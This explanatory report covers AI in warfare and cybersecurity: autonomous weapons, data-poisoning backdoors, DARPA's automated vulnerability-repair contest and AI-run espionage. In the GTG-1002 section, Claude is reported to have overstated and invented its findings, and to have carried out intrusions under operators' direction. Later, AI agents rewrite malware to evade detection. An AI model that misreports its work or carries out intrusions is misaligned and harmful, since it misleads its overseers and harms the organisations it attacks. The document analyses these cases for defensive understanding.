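An autonomous weapon runs on software for as long as it is in use, so an attacker can interfere with it at any point, whereas computer security no longer applies to a poison or pathogen once somebody has made it. Hendrycks and Mazeika used aerial combat as their military example. When they wrote, AI had beaten a human pilot only in a simulator. By late 2026, AI was flying real fighter aircraft in tests.

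### AI pilots

The simulated win came in August 2020 at the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulator gave the winning program its opponent's exact position at every moment, which a real aircraft has to estimate from sensor data.

Flight tests have since closed part of this gap. From 2023, DARPA had algorithms fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in close-range combat manoeuvres against a human-piloted F-16, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

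In April 2026 an AI agent steered the X-62A into intercept positions against a crewed T-38 jet, relying on an infrared pod to detect and track the T-38 (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Lockheed Martin, which makes the pod, counted 27 intercepts in eight flights. Intercepting one cooperative aircraft is much easier than fighting an opponent who shoots back.

The US Air Force plans to use similar software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside its fighters. It wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in total, and in June 2026 it gave production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In October an F-22 pilot gave one of Anduril's jets broad orders, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat. The pilot kept responsibility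 for higher-level tactical decisions, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, as Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* on 1 December. The Air Force describes these collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) as semi-autonomous. How much their software decides is probably coming to depend as much on what people permit as on what engineers can build.

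### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the expert group that prepares the talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a system may not know what it will strike, or when and where.

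This definition depends on what the weapon does, so it doesn't require AI. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot chooses the target, however much AI helps keep it in the air.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. It is harder to prove that a particular attack was autonomous. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any drone had selected a human target by itself. The same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval, so wreckage and video often cannot show whether an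 operator approved the attack.

Autonomous weapons need far less computing power than chatbots. *The LLM Mirage* describes Ukrainian forces running models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on boards about one-fourteenth as powerful as a high-end AI chip. Limits on access to the largest models and best chips therefore do little to stop a state or well-organised armed group from building a drone that recognises targets.

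### AI in nuclear command

No government has announced that software may launch nuclear weapons on its own. The closest known system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. If sensors indicated a nuclear strike and contact with the leadership was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch a retaliatory strike. By most accounts, the final step still required a person.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to do the same. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

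The Lima statement is narrower than the American commitment because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could judge whether a radar track is a missile and recommend a response without breaching the statement, as long as a person gave the order. The statement also provides for no inspections, and a nuclear state is unlikely to let a rival examine its command software.

A person acting on a false warning can still start a war. In November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American Air Defense Command and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment might give leaders more time to think. It could also remove the comparison that exposed the error, unless its designers kept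 the original sources available.

### How attackers could turn a weapon against its owner

The most direct way to misuse an autonomous weapon is to hijack it. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal spending for Congress, reported that a two-person test team had needed one hour to get into a weapon system and one day to take full control of it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a hostile takeover of an autonomous weapon. The standard defences are encrypted commands, software that accepts only authenticated updates, and as few connections as possible.

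An attacker can also deceive a weapon's sensors without tampering with its software. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used counterfeit GPS signals to divert a small civilian drone. Iran claimed to have captured an American surveillance drone this way in 2011, but US officials disputed this. Image recognition can also be deceived. In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle from most angles. A weapon that compares independent sensors is harder to fool, because a false GPS signal does not alter the readings of its motion sensors.

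Poisoned training data is hard to notice because a weapon trained on it can still pass its tests. Researchers at New York University showed in 2017 that they could train a road-sign classifier to work normally until somebody put a small sticker on a stop sign, which it then read as a speed limit sign. There is no public example involving a weapon. However, *The LLM Mirage* describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, and someone who slipped altered pictures into such a dataset might teach a weapon to overlook a ship. Developers can reduce this risk by recording where each picture came from and testing the model on images that a separate team collected.

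Warning systems can also give their owners false information. The 1979 alarm was an accident, and no public evidence shows that an intruder has ever made a warning network report a nuclear attack that wasn't happening. The closest documented case of deliberate deception is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010. It recorded normal readings and replayed them to the operators while the machines were failing. A warning network is safer if it uses different kinds of sensors on separate connections, so that one intrusion cannot corrupt them all.

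Security and human control can conflict. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, which is one reason militaries want drones that can finish an attack alone. Removing the link also prevents hijackers from using it to take over the drone, but then nobody can call off the attack if the drone has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier.

### The UN talks

Good security keeps intruders out of a weapon and makes it carry out its owner's orders more reliably, but it does not stop the owner from giving unlawful orders. International humanitarian law already requires states to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. States are discussing in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need additional rules.

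The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as the way to make autonomous weapons comply with the law. This wording is loose enough that an officer could argue that approving a search area for a drone swarm is appropriate control in some contexts.

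The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

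Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The CCW works by consensus, so a large majority cannot overrule the states most likely to use the weapons. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind states that stayed out.

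### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to restrain a military through its terms of sale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks over how the military could use Claude later failed. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

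In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later described the company's restrictions more broadly. He told CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

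The courts split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The government did not have to show malice, and it had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version after deployment. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

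The disputed law is meant to protect the government's technology from tampering, so the Pentagon was treating a supplier's safeguard as a security flaw. The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because a commander needs to know that a tool will not refuse a task or change during an operation. But any company that maintains software can alter it, and the same power lets it repair vulnerabilities. Under the majority's reasoning, as the law firm describes it, many suppliers could be security risks.

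Contract terms are a weak restraint because they bind only one supplier, and a military can buy from another or train small models of its own. Anthropic's two conditions also left room for much military work. According to CNBC, the Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states could restrain each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

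Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then covertly interfere with the training of its models. If that failed, it could openly attack the power plants or cooling systems that keep the data centres running, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this response would have little to gain from a rush for dominance. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotaging a large project is relatively easy.

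Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter. A state that launches a nuclear attack can expect devastating retaliation, but an AI company can restore a damaged model from a backup or move its work to another data centre. Iran continued to enrich uranium after Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges. Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage need not end a project. If rivals can repeatedly delay it, the leading state cannot count on finishing first and has more reason to negotiate.

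It is also hard to know when to act, because satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training method. A rival might therefore strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A threat to bomb data centres may not be credible either, since the target could treat the bombing as an act of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities and using inspections to reduce misunderstanding. These measures would help with accidents and false alarms, but inspections would require rivals to show one another their most valuable projects.

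MAIM also partly conflicts with cyberdefence. Its milder threats work only if a rival can get into AI companies' computers, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted those computers secured against theft. The two aims are partly compatible, because a company can guard its model weights closely while its power supply remains exposed. But if defenders keep out spies and saboteurs, a rival that still wants to stop the project can only attack openly. Better security could therefore make deterrence more dangerous, even as it makes theft less likely.

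MAIM would not restrain ordinary autonomous weapons either, because it depends on AI projects being large and visible. The small models in Ukrainian drones do not need a data centre that a rival could threaten.

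## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: finding and fixing flaws automatically

DARPA, the agency behind the AI dogfights, also tested whether AI could repair software without human help. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to August 2025, with the US health research agency ARPA-H as a partner. Competing teams built systems that searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities and wrote patches. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on such programs, which small groups of volunteers often maintain.

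### The contest

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. The best seven won $2 million each and a place in the final, according to DARPA (2024). The most detailed account of the final is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which finalists and organisers helped write. Each of the seven teams received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours, and nobody could step in if one broke down.

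The scored tasks came from 24 real programs written in C or Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. In some tasks a system had 12 hours to search a whole program, and in others it had six hours to check a recent change. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on old flaws rather than copying those exactly, because a language model might have seen the published fixes during training. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw, so any flaw the systems found there would have been in the program already.

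A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, because a maintainer who receives only a proof must still make the repair. Teams could also earn points by judging whether warnings from other tools were correct, and by matching each patch to its flaw. Late submissions earned as little as half the points. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy the penalty is negligible, but at 40 per cent it removes about 13 per cent of the score.

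### From a coding error to a working patch

Suppose a café's menu program reads a file that gives the day as a number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and looks up the dish in a list of seven. The programmer forgot to check that the number is between 0 and 6. If the file contains 7, the program looks for an eighth dish and prints whatever comes next in the computer's memory. This does no harm in a menu, but in a program that handles passwords the same mistake could leak them.

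The older way to find such an error is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered files and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzing needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes each file to the part under test. It also needs a sanitiser, an add-on that stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Without a sanitiser, the menu program might print gibberish and keep running, and the fuzzer would miss the error.

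Fuzzing works poorly when a valid file must begin with a code word and end with a correct checksum, because the program rejects almost every randomly changed file before reaching the flawed code. A language model can read the code, identify the missing check and work out what a valid file looks like. The finalists usually had the model write a short script to generate the file. Several teams also passed the model's failed attempts to the fuzzer, because a file that gets past the first checks may need only a small change to trigger the error.

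The system then has to prove the flaw is real. It runs the file containing 7, and the sanitiser stops the program. If no file causes a failure, the suspected flaw may be a mistake by the model. The system also groups failures with the same cause, so that files containing 7, 8 and 9 produce one report.

Next, a language model receives the failure report and the surrounding code and looks for the cause, which may be far from where the program stopped. Here it adds a line that rejects any number outside 0 to 6. The system rebuilds the program, runs the file again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the system sends the error message back to the model for another attempt.

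These checks can miss a bad patch. If the patch rejects only the number 7, the original file no longer causes a failure, but a file containing 8 still does. The organisers therefore tested each patch against the proofs that all the teams had submitted for that flaw. If the patch rejects every number above 5, it removes the memory error but also blocks Sunday's menu, and the project's tests will catch this only if one of them uses a Sunday file. Some finalists fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes or asked a second model to criticise the patch.

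### What the systems found and fixed

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the systems found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The 68 per cent is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those identified. The systems patched about 80 per cent of the flaws they found. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

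The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches were for Java programs, leaving the six real flaws in C programs unpatched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 of the flaws patched.

DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of each successful submission, which could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of matched findings. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. This works out at about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure overstates the cost of one repair because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but $152 is too low an estimate of the cost to find, prove and fix a flaw.

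Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, and Theori, another security company, came third with 210.7 after losing 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from its system continuing to run after its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through the final.

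To judge how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to language models. They also estimate that a system applying standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

The systems were weaker at fixing flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents proof of each planted flaw and asked them to fix it, then had people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches wrong, and 26 of the other's 57. Some of the wrong patches only hid the symptom, for instance by limiting how often a loop could run instead of correcting the error that made it endless. The finalists' systems made such mistakes too, though mostly less often.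 A maintainer might therefore have rejected some of the 43 patches that DARPA counted.

### What the contest did not test

The contest gave the systems source code they could build and test, and the organisers supplied the harnesses. Many organisations, however, run old or commercial software whose source code they do not have. Attackers also get in through weak passwords and careless settings, which a search of the code may not reveal.

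The contest also covered only the work up to submitting a patch. No maintainer had to approve it, no hospital had to install it, and no attacker was trying to use the flaw in the meantime. A better score therefore does not directly measure how much safer a hospital would be.

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. It offered another $1.4 million in prizes for building the technology into software that critical infrastructure uses. Zhang and colleagues expect adoption to be difficult, because the systems ran on large cloud clusters and many maintainers need something cheap that works on a single computer.

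Attackers can run the published systems too, but Zhang and colleagues think the benefit of faster repair outweighs this risk. It also usually takes further work to turn a file that crashes a program into a working exploit.

### Google and OpenAI take up the method

Google was developing similar tools while the contest was running. Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had found its first real-world flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In the summer of 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google said that only attackers knew about the flaw and that they were about to use it. It believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. Google refused to give details, according to SecurityWeek's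 *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders cannot check how close the attack was.

CodeMender, another Google DeepMind agent, writes the patches. According to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. It can also rewrite code so that a whole type of flaw becomes harmless. Google used it on parts of libwebp, an image library with a memory error that attackers had used to break into iPhones without the owner clicking on anything. The rewritten parts check that the program stays within its allotted memory, much as the repaired menu program does.

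In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, so some reports now arrive with a patch. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that many maintainers had received AI-written patches that took more time to review than they saved. Google tests each patch, has an engineer review it during the trial period, and sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

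OpenAI first opened its agent, then called Aardvark, to a small group of testers, and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. In 30 days the agent scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. Fourteen flaws it reported in open-source projects received official identification numbers. OpenAI wrote that false alarms had fallen by more than half during testing, but it did not publish the false-alarm rate or how many findings users had fixed.

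OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, provides some firmer evidence. Its developers announced twelve new vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026, and the security company AISLE says that its AI system found all of them. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) presents this as an example of AI security research working well. The credit is AISLE's own claim, but OpenSSL's developers took the flaws seriously enough to publish them.

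Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that language models now draft fixes for most vulnerabilities in the company's Chrome browser. Two recent versions of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. AI also found a flaw that had been in the code for over 13 years.

Chrome's code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive it. Google calls this delay the "patch gap". The company can assess a flaw and write, test and release a fix in one or two days, but the fix takes effect only after the browser restarts, and people put that off. Google is therefore testing two security releases a week and researching ways to update the browser while it runs.

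### AI defenders against AI attackers

A defender also has to deal with intruders who exploit flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested whether AI agents could do this on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled hacking groups that often work for states.)

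The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller one. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started, and both then worked for about five and a half hours. Each combination of group, defender and range ran once, for a total of 20 runs.

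| Range | Defending model | Runs counted as compromised | Machines the attacker took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 2 to 8, average 4.6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 5 of 5 | 6 to 12, average 9.8 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | None |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 5 | None in four runs, 2 in one |

The enterprise range represented a technology company with about 20 machines, some of which still had their default passwords. In eight of the ten runs, the attacker used a default password to take over the defender's security software, which could run commands on machines across the network. In the military range, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, firewalls and separate network segments kept the attackers near the edge of the network, even when they tried tens of thousands of passwords.

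Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout decided the result and that changing passwords beforehand was the most useful thing a defender did. Spotting the attacker quickly mattered less. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and the attacker still took every machine, including the defender's own. In another run the attacker controlled the whole company network within 84 minutes, unnoticed. Some defenders made matters worse, for instance by leaving a readable password in a script meant to secure the machines.

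However, in earlier work on the same two ranges, an AI attacker facing no defender needed about four hours for the enterprise network and about 48 for the military one. An attacker with five and a half hours might therefore have produced much the same split between the ranges if nobody had defended either network. The new experiment had no undefended runs, and the ranges differed in their passwords as well as their layout, so it cannot show what caused the split.

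The count of ten out of ten also slightly overstates the attackers' success. The paper defines a compromise as control of the company's central account system or of at least three machines reached by moving through the network, but in one enterprise run the attacker held only two firewalls. The military run in which the attacker took two machines counted as a defence, because the break-in came after the defender's session had ended.

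Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran all the agents, and one author works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the simulated networks. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. Alias Robotics sells alias2-mini to defenders, so it benefits from the paper's claim that the small model achieved the same "strategic" results as Opus 4.6. That claim fits poorly with the results on the enterprise range, where alias2-mini lost about twice as many machines as Opus 4.6.

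## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Anthropic's Claude

In *Synthetic APTs*, copies of Claude imitated state hackers on simulated networks. Months before that experiment, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic found what it believes was a state group using Claude against real organisations. It calls the group GTG-1002, after "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who abuse AI. Most public information about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

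### How the campaign worked

Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, some of them into government agencies and major technology companies, but did not name the victims or give an exact number.

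The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer. They had built a framework around it, a program that gave work to several copies of Claude at once and tracked the results. The copies relied on ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers.

An operator began each attack by giving Claude a target. Claude surveyed the target's computers, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them. Once inside, it collected passwords and other credentials, worked out what each one opened and moved through the network. It then searched databases, copied data and sorted it by its likely value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes so that an operator could resume an attack days later. Anthropic found signs that the attackers handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

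The operators made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. They approved the move from surveying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to move further into its network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator's review took five to twenty minutes.

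Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At the busiest point Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first put the rate at thousands per second in its summary of the case and corrected this the next day. An estimate based on requests cannot include the work of building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

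Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its findings, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. This obstacle will probably shrink as models become more reliable, so defenders should not count on it.

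### What a model provider can see and do

Anthropic could detect the campaign because every request to Claude passed through its own service. A provider in this position receives the customer's instructions, the model's replies and, when the model works as an agent, the output of the commands it runs. During an intrusion, these can include the names of the targets, the exploit code and the stolen files. Anthropic noticed, for example, that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote, and concluded that the model was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

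A single request may look innocent, because companies hire security testers to scan their networks and try to break in. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it did not publish the exact signals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the company finds abusive accounts through automated safeguards, such as classifiers, and investigations by its staff.

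Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. The bans cut off the hackers' access to Claude but could not remove them from networks they had already entered, and other teams may have had access to those networks by then. The warnings were probably more useful to the breached organisations than the bans, because only those organisations could shut the hackers out, by closing the flaw and replacing the stolen credentials.

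A ban takes effect only after someone has recognised a pattern of misuse, and by then GTG-1002 had breached several organisations. Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited requests, such as help with developing ransomware, as they arrive. Security professionals whose work resembles an attacker's can apply for trusted access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

These measures work only while the attacker uses the provider's service, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. In another case, Google's researchers found a China-linked group that used a switching tool to query Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Each company could see only part of the operation.

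Other attackers use stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys and mixed the requests in with the owners' traffic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The provider cannot monitor attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

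### What security researchers doubted

Security researchers objected within days that they could check very little of Anthropic's account. The company had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, which organisations use to search their own records for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that defenders could not act on anything in the report. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to intervene. The Stack pointed out that the security company Volexity had included such indicators in its report a month earlier on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

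Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Keeping them private may avoid alerting the hackers, but it does not help a small manufacturer outside those agreements, and it leaves the public relying on Anthropic's word for most of the account.

Some critics saw a commercial motive. The security professional Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had an interest too, since it released open-weight models. Anthropic stands to gain if security teams follow its advice to adopt AI for defence. But it also had to admit that spies had used its product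 to break into companies and government agencies, which reflects badly on its safeguards. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not make the account false.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees that the tools were off-the-shelf but claims that AI let a few operators do far more with them. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If one operator can now do the work of ten, a group of the same size can attempt about ten times as many intrusions, and defenders need one more "nine" of reliability (stopping 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%, for example) just to keep up. Familiar techniques can therefore do more damage, especially to organisations that never put the existing defences in place.

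People disagree about how autonomous the campaign was partly because they count different things. Claude made nearly all the requests, but people chose the targets and approved each escalation. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". It falls between the two categories in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* because a human stayed in charge, as in uplift, but the AI carried out most of the attack, as in autonomy. The case also does not show that AI lets beginners carry out espionage, because skilled people had to build the attack framework first. Anthropic's statement that less experienced groups could now "potentially" mount such attacks is a prediction.

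Some also doubted China's role, and China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. As evidence of a link to China, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. He also noted that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had their own, and suggested that they may have wanted to be seen. The office hours are weak evidence, because a private company working for hire could keep them too. The overlaps in infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them.

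### What AI companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's later publications address some of these criticisms. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) had used it to move through a network after breaking in. GTG-1002 was therefore unusual in having Claude carry out the whole intrusion. It scored the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's new risk scale.

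The share of accounts the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures do not show how common misuse is.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. This time it included indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, as Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The report still gave no figure for total misuse. The table compares GTG-1002 with three of the newer cases.

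| Group | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Organisations targeted | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A "handful" of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked hackers | More than 20 | Mail records from at least eight organisations, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 | Data from an education company and a government agency, and access to a retailer's systems |
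| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

Anthropic's evidence on GTG-20006 matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, militaries and drone makers, and it also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they no longer did. Indicators of compromise are less useful against such a group, because it can change a known file faster than defenders can circulate a warning about it.

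The same hackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests who interested them. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's account covered the theft and the delivery of malware, while Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude to prepare and run their operations, so sharing intelligence can give defenders a fuller picture.

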